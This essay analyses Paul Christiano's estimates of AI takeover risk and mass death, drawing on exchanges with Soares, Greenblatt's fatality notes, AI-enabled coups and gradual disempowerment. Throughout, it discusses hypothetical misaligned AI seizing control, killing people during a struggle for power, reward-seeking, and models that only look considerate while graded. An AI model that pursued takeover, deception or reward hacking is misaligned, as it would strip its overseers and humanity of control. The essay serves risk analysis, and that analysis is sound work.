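The most useful evidence on whether AI can help with alignment would be a model that could predict, at least as well as human experts, which safety proposals later worked. That would support Christiano's hope that AI can help people both produce and judge research.

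Yudkowsky and Soares would probably change their minds least, because they think alignment methods will face their real test only with a system that could already kill everyone. Methods that kept working without repairs through several large jumps in ability would be stronger evidence against their view than good behavior from any single model.

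## Whether most people would die in an AI takeover

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most people die because of one, so he thought a takeover was about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them. He didn't explain this in the post, but he defended a similar figure in other online discussions, where he wrote that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that it was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

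The even split reflects two opposing considerations. Sparing people would take almost none of a powerful AI system's resources, so even slight concern for them could keep them alive. But AI systems might also kill people while fighting for control, or have goals that conflict with human survival, and slight concern might not be enough to stop them.

### What sparing people would cost

AI systems that had taken over might cover Earth with factories and power plants until people could no longer live there. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would slow this expansion by closer to a month than a year. He estimated that killing everyone could gain the systems between a billionth and a trillionth of their eventual resources.

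The fraction is so small because these systems could eventually use the resources of other galaxies. The universe is expanding, so every delay puts some of those galaxies out of reach. If the reachable resources shrank to nothing at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion of them.

Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend more than that on things they barely care about, and he pointed out that they would spend far more on treating fictional characters well. An AI system with an equally weak concern for humans could devote enough resources to keep them alive.

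### Where slight concern could come from

In a comment under his estimate, Christiano wrote that the chance of survival depends mainly on AI systems "caring a small amount about humans". He named several ways this could come about and found all of them plausible, but gave no probabilities.

One reason an AI might spare people after a takeover is that it learned some ordinary morality in training. Companies train models on human writing, which mostly treats killing people for a trivial gain as monstrous, and then reward the models for being considerate. This might leave a model with enough concern for people to let them live, though not enough to let them stay in charge. Or the training might only teach the model to look considerate while someone is grading it.

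Messy values are another possible source of concern for people. Like humans, an AI system might not have one simple goal. To use invented numbers, if a system had 200 independent weak desires, each with a 1 percent chance of including some concern for people, the chance that at least one did would be 87 percent. The real chance could be much lower, since the desires would all come from the same training and might all lack that concern.

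A reader objected that AI systems could acquire less welcome desires in the same way, such as enjoying power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI system might care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. He saw much less reason for spite to develop in training than in human evolution, and his 50 percent estimate already allowed for such cases.

The strangest reason an AI system might spare people is *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other wants and provide some of it, because each expects the other to reason the same way. If the universe contains many civilizations and some of them kept control of their AI, those civilizations might set aside a little territory for the goals of a distant AI system that spares its makers. A system that could predict this would have a reason to spare people, though it would never see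 the territory.

Christiano also mentioned *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which doesn't require a specific bargain. An AI system might reason that distant agents who think as it does will probably make the same choice. If it is kind to humans, that would then be evidence that those agents are being kind to whatever it values.

He thought reasons of this general type mattered more than kindness for its own sake. That makes his 50 percent estimate hard to check, because it depends partly on how future AI systems will handle very speculative philosophy.

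### The exchange with Soares

Soares (2023), Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued the opposite in *But why would the AI kill us?*, saying that an AI system with no concern for humans would kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy. The sun has much more energy, but the system could take both, and Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun in solar collectors. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and killing them would probably be easier than watching them forever.

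He compared humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around. Soares agreed that an AI system that liked having people around would keep them, but he thought making it care even a tiny bit was "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

Christiano replied in the comments that this last claim was where they really disagreed, and that Soares had hardly argued for it. He reasoned that because sparing people would take so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against them would matter more than the energy in their bodies. He could see the chance that an AI would care slightly about people being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

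He also thought several other reasons for mass death were more likely than total indifference. He considered the most likely to be that AI systems at war with one another might strip Earth of resources, because a few days' lead could decide the war. A weak system might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to make them harmless. A system might also want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the whole planet into a data center.

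Soares answered that he had written only about an indifferent AI system. He didn't expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single system could gain a decisive advantage. He considered it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something *like* humans. But he thought such a system might replace people with a version it preferred, which he would count as killing them. He said evidential cooperation had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

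The two continued the discussion in the comments on another of Soares's posts. Soares argued that there are many ways to care about someone's preferences and that most would end badly. For example, a system might grant every wish immediately, and only very careful people would come through that well. It would also have to decide whether to let a baby grow up. Christiano replied that someone who is trying to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat toward thinking that an AI system might keep people alive but warp them.

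Christiano's case against near-certain death is stronger than the case for it, since an AI system doesn't need to understand human wishes perfectly to notice that people don't want to die. His positive case, that AI systems might care about people, is weaker. Humans are his only example of an intelligent species that cares about weaker creatures, and he conceded that evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, whereas companies keep training AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness lowered a system's scores, enough training would remove it.

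### Deaths during the struggle and afterwards

In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but they show where an AI's slight concern for people would help and where it wouldn't.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies | Average share killed |
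|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% | – |
| The struggle to gain and keep power | – | 5% | 25% |

The figures for the struggle apply only if expansion doesn't kill everyone. Greenblatt combined the causes to get his 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expected about 35 percent of people to die. That adds roughly 25 points, bringing the expected share of people killed in a takeover to about 50 percent.

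An AI system's slight concern for people matters most for deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt gave an 85 percent chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. For example, competing systems might be unable to agree to slow down, or a system might never act on such a low priority. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raised the chance that most people survive the expansion to about 75 percent, because some systems might care more than slightly and others might not want to expand quickly.

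Even then, survival could be grim. A system with very little concern might keep people in a shelter while its factories boiled the oceans.

An AI system could lose the struggle for control by sparing people, so one that cared about humans only slightly might release a pandemic if that improved its chances. Greenblatt expected weaker systems to kill more people, because they would have more trouble winning without mass killing, and failed attempts could also be deadly. But a system that still needed human allies might have good reason to avoid killing people.

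A reader of the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected to the inference that an AI system that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. An AI system might likewise prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still choose an extra galaxy over keeping them alive.

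Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount was. He pointed out that most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The objection still shows that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare humans just because doing so took a tiny share of its resources, since a system that cares only about the total amount of something it can produce will always prefer the galaxy.

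Greenblatt's 50 percent is the average share of people killed in a takeover, while Christiano's is the chance that a takeover kills more than half. Greenblatt's figures are consistent with different chances that most people die. If about a third of people die in every takeover without extinction, the chance is only 25 percent. If nearly everyone dies in about a third of those takeovers and almost nobody dies in the rest, it is about 50 percent.

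In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of forum posts, Levin expects a takeover to kill either nearly everyone or almost no one. Levin argues that people would fight back against an AI system that was making Earth uninhabitable, so it would either lose early or decide to kill everyone left. Plane accidents follow a similar pattern, in that most kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average, far above Greenblatt's estimate.

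Christiano put the chance that most people would die at 20 percent, close to the share of humanity he expected to be killed. These figures fit an all-or-nothing pattern, in which either nearly everyone dies or almost no one does. They would also fit many partial catastrophes whose effects on the two figures happened to balance out.

### The ten-year limit

The 11 percent leaves out deaths after the ten-year window, so 11 out of 22 may understate how deadly takeovers are. If takeovers that killed most people after that window added 3 percentage points, the chance that a takeover kills most people would be 14 out of 22, or 64 percent.

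Christiano said that almost all of the takeover probability fell within the window, but that doesn't settle whether the deaths would too, because people could die long after AI systems took over. For example, a takeover in year eight might leave most people alive until factories made the planet uninhabitable in year fifteen. Greenblatt counted extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover.

Christiano probably didn't expect many late deaths, though, because he also gave about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions, with no time limit. "Billions" could mean fewer than half of all people, so the two estimates don't measure exactly the same thing.

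### Who should care about the answer

Christiano said he hadn't thought deeply about whether people would survive a takeover. He agreed that it matters whether the chance of everyone dying is 10, 50 or 90 percent, but the exact figure had little effect on his priorities. He considered any of those risks unacceptably high, and he also wanted humanity to build a flourishing civilization, which a takeover could prevent even if everyone lived. Greenblatt likewise thought moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what most people do.

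Whether a takeover would kill most people matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying powerful AI by ten years would cut the chance of takeover from 22 to 11 percent, but that a person would have an 8 percent chance of dying during the delay from a disease the AI could have cured. If takeovers kill 90 percent of people, the delay lowers that person's risk of dying in a takeover by about 10 points, which outweighs the risk from disease. If they kill 50 percent, it lowers the risk by only 5.5 points, and the person is safer without the delay. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term future could support the delay in both cases.

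A commenter under Soares's post argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If so, telling them that death is nearly certain when the odds are closer to even would mislead them about the outcome they care about most. Soares doubted that people would keep those priorities after thinking them through.

In September 2026, Christiano wrote that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, "most people could die". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that two months later he told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He gave no separate figure for how deadly a takeover would be on either occasion, so it isn't clear whether he still thinks the odds of surviving one are about even.

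## The half of the 46 percent that is not AI takeover

Christiano estimated that humanity ruins its prospects without an AI takeover in 24 of every 100 futures with powerful AI. In 9 of them, most people die, for reasons such as a more destructive war or terrorism. In the other 15, most people live, but humanity permanently damages itself in some other way. His examples were "driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments". AI systems could obey their owners in all 24, so solving alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

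### A century of weapons in ten years

Christiano gave only an outline of how the 9 percent would come about, in which AI and other technologies speed up change and then something else kills people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives more detail. In it, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research AI systems can do is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once the two are roughly equal.

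Some of that progress would go into weapons. Engineered diseases could spread faster than natural ones and kill nearly everyone they infect. A lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, so a country might build such a force in secret. New technology could also make countries more willing to attack. A country that expected its rival to have working missile defenses soon might strike before they were in place.

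Christiano's threshold for mass death is very high, though. Most humans would have to die, which today means more than four billion people. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, and even the same death rate worldwide would not meet the threshold.

Fast technological progress alone could account for his figure. The 9 points imply about a 12 percent chance of mass death in futures without a takeover. Suppose the danger depends on how much technology people develop rather than how many years pass. If the ten years contain a century of progress, a risk of about 0.12 percent for each ordinary year's worth of progress would give 12 percent. At that rate, a century of ordinary progress would have an 88 percent chance of passing without such a catastrophe, so the absence of one in the last century is only weak evidence against a risk that high.

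This reconstruction leaves out the important danger that people don't think any faster when technology speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course. Defenses, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and lamps that kill germs indoors, would also improve faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years, but they don't say by how much.

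### Whether these harms come "from AI"

Christiano wouldn't call all of these deaths "from AI", so a reader asked what to name the 46 percent as a whole. One suggestion was "x-risk driven by explosive (technological) growth".

The label affects which remedies people consider. An aligned AI system could still design a weapon for the government that owns it. On the calculation above, slowing AI down wouldn't remove the risk by itself, because the same century of progress would carry the same 12 percent risk, spread over a hundred years instead of ten. Slowing down would help to the extent that people used the extra time to prepare well.

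The 9 percent also covers deaths that are a direct consequence of building AI. These could include deaths in a war that one country began to keep another from finishing a powerful system. It seems fair to attribute those deaths to AI, even though people would have given all the orders.

### Choices people can't take back

Christiano didn't explain the 15 percent for other irreversible mistakes. An essay he published in 2021 suggests what his reasoning may have been, though he didn't connect it to the figure.

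The essay distinguishes competition from deliberation. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Deliberation means working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Christiano expected AI to make competition faster and more complicated. He feared that before people had worked out what they wanted, they would end up with whatever values and institutions helped them win.

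Aligned AI might help to separate the two. People could have AI systems earn money and defend them while they took years to think. Christiano saw several ways this could fail:

- People usually think better when they talk to others, but those others may be trying to manipulate them, and AI would make the manipulation more effective.
- Two rivals might agree to treat each other well while neither knows who will end up stronger. Once one is clearly ahead, that chance is gone.
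- Competition also punishes some bad ideas. A community that believes nonsense normally loses out to more sensible ones, but if AI keeps it rich and safe, it may never have to reconsider.

In the comments under the essay, Christiano described the ability to lock in a mistaken view as one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could make such commitments possible. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty, and the systems might keep enforcing it after both countries came to regret it.

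For example, suppose two countries each fear that the other will give its AI systems the vote and then copy them by the billion to control any government the two might share. They consider a treaty under which no AI system will ever have legal rights. AI enforcers that neither country can switch off would block any amendment. Without these enforcers, the treaty would be worth little, because whichever country became more powerful could cancel it.

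One of the leaders values this treaty at 60. She would value a wiser treaty, negotiated after twenty years of study, at 100, but she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that by then her rival will be strong enough to dictate terms worth nothing to her. Waiting is therefore worth 50 on average, so she signs. If she put that chance at 30 percent, waiting would be worth 70, and she would wait. The other leader makes the same calculation.

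Both could have had 100 if each had trusted the other not to race ahead. Humanity as a whole had little reason to hurry. Christiano guessed that each year of delay in settling space reduces its value by about a billionth.

Twenty years later, researchers establish that many AI systems can suffer. Both countries now want to change the treaty, and the enforcers stop them. This seems to belong in the 15 percent and not under takeover, because people chose the rule and the AI enforcers are doing what people built them to do. It would count even though people discovered the mistake after the ten-year window, because they had made it irreversible during that window.

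### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo gave disasters without a takeover a much lower probability, because he thought that derailing the world would take active effort. History gives this view some support, since the world recovered from two world wars and no tyranny has been permanent.

Christiano answered that the world does have reasonable protection against extinction. Takeover and other failures are different, in his view, because they have "no outer feedback loop" to keep things on track. He didn't elaborate, but a plague is an example of a disaster with such a loop. People see others dying and stay away from one another, so the disease runs out of people to infect. There may be no similar pressure to correct a society that gradually adopts false beliefs or signs a treaty it will regret.

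Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest why such pressure has existed until now and how AI could remove it. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat people. If AI systems do the work and the fighting, a country could stay rich and powerful even if its people are miserable or deluded.

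This weakens the argument from history, because every society that recovered from its mistakes depended on people. Ngo could still be right, since people would continue to notice many problems and AI could help them think. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

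But they don't expect aligned AI to solve every problem. Some of the decisions will come before there is a superintelligence to ask, and an agreement to share power may be possible only before anyone has gained a lead.

### Coups and the meaning of "irreversibly"

The permanent dystopia in Christiano's list could begin with a coup. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to seize a country. A coup today requires help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others, but AI systems could replace these people.

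Davidson and his coauthors worry about three ways that people could use AI to seize power. A head of state might deploy AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer might secretly build loyalty to itself into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Because a human still gives the orders, a successful coup of this kind belongs in the 15 percent if the regime is permanent, or the 9 percent if the fighting kills most people. It could also turn into an AI takeover. In an online discussion of the work, one commenter pointed out that people attempting a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power and would have few humans left to control it. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself.

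Many coups wouldn't count toward the 46 percent, because people could eventually undo them. Dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, when his supporters abandoned him or when another country defeated him. An army of loyal machines removes only the risk of being abandoned. If the dictator is mortal and has powerful foreign rivals, people may outlive the regime.

Making a regime permanent would take more. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could store and copy a regime's values unchanged, much as people copy scriptures, and that a world government would have no rivals to defeat it. Even then, whether the regime lasts could depend largely on what the AI systems obey. The immortal dictator whom yefreitor imagined under Young's charts might eventually grow kinder. He could then end the tyranny if the AI systems obey him, but if they enforce a constitution he wrote in his first year,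 he might be unable to change it.

Yefreitor thought that rule by a small group was far more likely than rule by one person, and much less likely to turn bizarre. That would be another reason to doubt that the typical AI dictatorship ruins the future forever.

The condition "irreversibly" is also very hard to meet over long periods. A regime with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of collapse below one in a million. If people eventually recovered in a third of the cases Christiano counted in the 15 percent, his total would fall from 46 to 41, even though some people might have spent their whole lives under the regime.

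Dictatorship may not have been his main worry, either. In the 2021 discussion he called totalitarianism "a small minority of the risk" that people would lock in a mistaken view. He wasn't sure a totalitarian society would be any worse in this respect than a global democracy.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues note that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60 percent of national income in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that insist on employing humans will lose to companies that don't. People will then have less to spend, so businesses will have less reason to make what people want.

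Governments could change in the same way. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would, like one funded by oil, have less need to keep its citizens productive or content. Citizens might ask it to redistribute the money, but they would then be relying on a government that no longer needed them. Elections could continue while AI systems wrote the laws and politicians followed the systems' advice. In the milder version, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

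Where a slow loss of control belongs in Christiano's figures depends on how it ends. He defines takeover by who governs the world, not by how quickly they came to power. If AI systems end up in charge and don't care much about people, the outcome belongs in the 22 percent, even if people handed over control voluntarily. Christiano described a slow loss of control in a 2019 essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their argument. His estimate probably already included much of this danger, so adding it to the 46 percent would count that part twice.

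In another version, each AI system does what its owner asks, but competition forces the owners to keep asking for things that are bad for people. This version fits better in the 15 percent, or in the 9 percent if most people die within the ten years, though they might die later. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that led to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

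*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions these accounts' shared assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Progress could stall if customers ran out of money, or if unrest shut down data centers and chip factories. People might then have a chance to regain control, but they could also be recovering from a collapse.

### Why the support for these figures is so thin

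Many people who work on AI safety think some of these dangers deserve more attention. In the February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources to go toward preventing humans from using AI to take over, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents wanted slightly less to go toward preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AI to take longer to match human workers.

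A critic objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views and given them widely read memos promoting this priority. One of the organizers replied that attendees themselves had voted for many of the memos, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Either way, respondents were judging where additional resources should go. Someone who thinks a coup is less likely than an AI takeover could still want more work on coups because so few people are doing any, so the result is not evidence for the 15 percent figure.

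Researchers can test models for reward-seeking, which is relevant to the takeover figures, but they have no comparable experiment for whether countries will sign a disastrous treaty or whether a society will go crazy. The 9 percent is somewhat easier to think about than the 15 percent because there are records of wars and epidemics, though none of those events killed more than half of humanity.

The 15 percent also covers very different dangers, and Christiano didn't divide it among them. One reader, struck by the figure, mistakenly took it to mean that he thought people "going crazy" was about as likely as AI takeover. Another asked how likely the different possible dystopias were, since a world like Orwell's *1984* would be far less bad than one built to torture people as efficiently as possible. The post gives no such breakdown.

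Christiano argued in 2019 that any particular danger is unlikely to reduce the expected value of the future by as much as 10 percent, because if many did, hardly any value would be left. Many smaller dangers can still add up to a large risk. Among futures with no takeover or mass death, his figures imply a 22 percent chance of some other irreversible mistake, which ten independent dangers with a 2.4 percent chance each would produce. A total made up this way is hard to test, because ruling out any one of the ten would barely change it.

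The closest thing to a second estimate comes from the discussion of the 2021 essay. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had influenced Christiano's thinking on these questions, thought people's failure to think things through would easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid would destroy 10 percent, and that harder-to-avoid mistakes would destroy another 10 percent.

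These are shares of value lost over all time, so they aren't directly comparable with a probability over ten years, but they show how far two people who had discussed the subject at length could differ. If the 22 percent chance of another irreversible mistake were 50 percent, Christiano's 46 percent total would rise to about 66 percent.

Christiano saw little empirical support for the idea that societies would get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai admitted that direct evidence was hard to find, since nobody can see the far future, and pointed instead to how badly people around him already argued about politics.

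Evidence on the gradual loss of influence may be easier to collect. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. If ordinary people kept their incomes and political influence as AI took over more of the work, that would be a reason to lower the 15 percent. It would be much weaker evidence about the risk of a hasty treaty between two governments, which could happen suddenly.

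## How his estimates compare from 2019 to 2026

Christiano has estimated AI risk many times since 2019, giving figures of 10, 22, 46, 4 and 15 percent and "a coin flip". Much of the variation comes from changes in the question. The 2023 figures assume that someone builds powerful AI. The main 2026 figures cover a period starting on the day he gave them, so they also allow for the chance that powerful AI doesn't arrive within that period.

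The earliest figure comes from a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Christiano said that failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. In October 2023, six months after the post, he gave Patel an interview. Patel's summary lists his estimates as 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040 but doesn't name the event, which is presumably something close to powerful AI. The 2026 figures come from his September statement on joining the OpenAI board, three lectures he gave in Toronto in November, and a second interview with Patel a week later.

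| Date | Outcome | Time window | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Value lost through failure to align AI | None | None | About 10% of the future's expected value |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | None, but almost all within ten years of powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most people die | Ten years from powerful AI | Same | 20% |
| April 2023 | Irreversibly bad future | Ten years from powerful AI | Same | 46% |
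| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | None | No effort to avoid it | About 50% |
| October 2023 | Very advanced AI arrives | By 2030; by 2040 | None | 15%; 40% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | "significantly more than" 10% |
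| November 2026 | Superintelligence arrives | One year | No slowing | About one in three |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |

The 2019 figure of 10 percent is an expected loss of the future's value, while the 2023 figure of 22 percent is a probability of takeover. If every takeover destroyed all of that value, a 10 percent loss would mean a 10 percent chance of takeover, less than half the 2023 figure. But if the average takeover destroyed half of it, a 22 percent chance would mean an 11 percent loss, almost the same as in 2019. Christiano thought takeovers would be pretty bad on average but not always terrible, so it isn't clear that he grew more worried between 2019 and 2023.

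### The September 2026 estimate

In the September figures, the 15 percent for all three years includes the 4 percent for the first. Out of 100 futures, people lose control in 4 during the first year and in 11 of the remaining 96 during the next two. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 6 percent a year in years two and three (0.96 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.85). So Christiano thought each of the later years would be about one and a half times as dangerous as the first.

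One of his two main reasons for thinking the danger was close was that AI might soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do this fully within 18 months. Each improvement in training would then also improve the AI researchers, and a company could run more of them. Diminishing returns and a shortage of computing hardware would work against this feedback. Christiano called the evidence very uncertain but thought the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nine years or so since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

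The other reason was reward-seeking, an old worry of Christiano's. By September he believed recent incidents had shown that it was not just theoretical. In Toronto he gave the Mythos 5 attack on a software project as an example, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

A rapid intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and leave little time before mistakes became catastrophic. Christiano wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

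This is a good argument that the risk over the next few years isn't negligible, but it doesn't explain why the first-year figure is 4 percent rather than 2 or 8.

### What he said in November

Christiano opened his first lecture, on 9 November, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Unlike his 2023 definition, this one has no exception for AI systems that care about people, but it seems to describe the same danger.

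Accounts of the coin flip differ slightly:

- Wells quotes the phrase itself and explains in his own words that it applies to the next three years if AI development continues as rapidly as possible.
- Wilkins gives the condition as building AI as quickly and easily as possible.
- EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) also reports a three-year window, but gives the condition as AI labs failing to take proactive steps. This article is less reliable on detail. It has the lectures ending on 13 November, while the organizer's page, AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026), has them ending on the 11th.
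- Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can, with no time limit.

All four make the figure conditional on how developers behave, so it isn't Christiano's forecast of what will happen. He said it was hard to put a number on "high" for the risk he actually expected over three years. Wells reports that Christiano hoped this risk was below 50 percent because he hoped governments would slow AI development, though he thought it would still be exceptionally high if they did.

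Christiano's wording is more exact in the interview Patel published on 16 November. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the OpenAI board. When Patel asked about the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity, he answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He gave a higher figure if developers go full speed, so the first answer presumably allows for some slowing.

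### Whether November was a revision

Christiano could still have believed exactly 4 percent when he answered "more like 10" two months later, in November, because 4 is closer to 10 than to 1 when distance is measured by ratio. Four is four times as large as 1, while 10 is only two and a half times as large as 4.

The year he was estimating for also shifted, from one ending in September 2027 to one ending in November 2027 in the interview. By his own September figures, replacing two months at the first year's rate with two at the second year's adds only about 0.3 points, so the shift explains very little.

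Some evidence suggests that he had become more worried. He told Patel that very powerful AI had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to a finding by METR and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. The mathematical results mostly came out after his September statement, so he had new evidence. But he told his Toronto audience that the field had been on an extremely alarming course for three to six months, a period that began before September.

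He had probably raised his estimate somewhat, but it's unclear from his words by how much. He didn't give 10 percent as his estimate, and he gave no new three-year figure to replace the 15. A literal 10 percent would change the odds from 24 to 1 against to 9 to 1 against, which is more than the halving or doubling he described as ordinary day-to-day variation. If each of the following two years were equally dangerous, the risk over three years would be 27 percent, not 15.

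### From calendar years to powerful AI

To compare the 15 percent of September 2026 with the 2023 figures, we need to know how likely Christiano thought it was that powerful AI would arrive within the three years. He gave no such number. If people can lose control only after someone builds powerful AI, the conversion is a division:

risk given powerful AI = 15% ÷ chance that powerful AI arrives within three years

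**Illustration, with assumed chances of arrival**

| Chance that powerful AI arrives within three years | Implied risk of losing control, given that it does |
|---|---|
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 68% | 22% |
| 100% | 15% |

If powerful AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time, Christiano's newer estimate of 15 percent implies a 30 percent risk given that it does arrive, somewhat higher than his 2023 estimate of 22 percent. If the chance is 68 percent, the implied risk is about 22 percent, the same as in 2023. I compare the newer estimate with his 2023 total for AI takeover, 22 percent, rather than the 15 percent he gave for takeover by human-built systems, because in the scenario he now fears most, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

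The converted figure is too low as a ten-year risk because it counts only losses of control before September 2029. If powerful AI arrived in the thirtieth month, only six months would be left for people to lose control of it. But the figure is too high if people could also lose control to weaker systems. If such cases made up 3 of the 15 percentage points, the converted figure would be 24 percent instead of 30, assuming a 50 percent chance of powerful AI.

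His November answers give a rough idea of where he might fall in the table. He thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. At the same chance each year, that comes to about 70 percent over three years. Dividing 15 by 70 gives 21 percent, almost the same as in 2023. But the 70 percent assumes no slowing, and he told Patel it was "pretty likely" that people would need to slow the process in some way, which lowers the chance of arrival and raises the implied risk. Powerful AI also needn't be as capable as superintelligence, which raises the chance of arrival and lowers the implied risk. Anything from about 20 to 35 percent seems a fair reading, and given how much his answers vary, that isn't clearly different from 22 percent.

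### Earlier dates, or more danger?

His timelines changed much more. In October 2023 he gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, which works out to between 2 and 3 percent a year. Three years later he gave about 33 percent for a single year, assuming no slowdown. The yearly figure rose more than tenfold, though the two estimates may be for slightly different kinds of AI.

This alone could account for the higher near-term risk. In 2023 he gave a 15 percent chance of very advanced AI by 2030 and a 22 percent chance of takeover once it exists, which together imply a risk of about 3 percent from AI built by 2030. In September 2026 he put the risk at 15 percent for a period ending in 2029. His estimate of the near-term risk had grown more than fourfold, though his view of how dangerous powerful AI would be might have changed very little. Mowshowitz made a similar observation, writing that Christiano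 could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

This explanation only partly accounts for the coin flip. The estimate resembles the 50 percent chance he gave in 2023 of takeover by human-built systems if nobody tried to avoid it. But in 2023 he assumed that powerful AI would arrive, while the new estimate includes the chance that it won't. If there is a 70 percent chance of superintelligence within three years on the fastest path, and takeover requires it, an overall risk of 50 percent implies a risk of about 71 percent once it arrives. So he may also have come to see a hasty transition as more dangerous since 2023.

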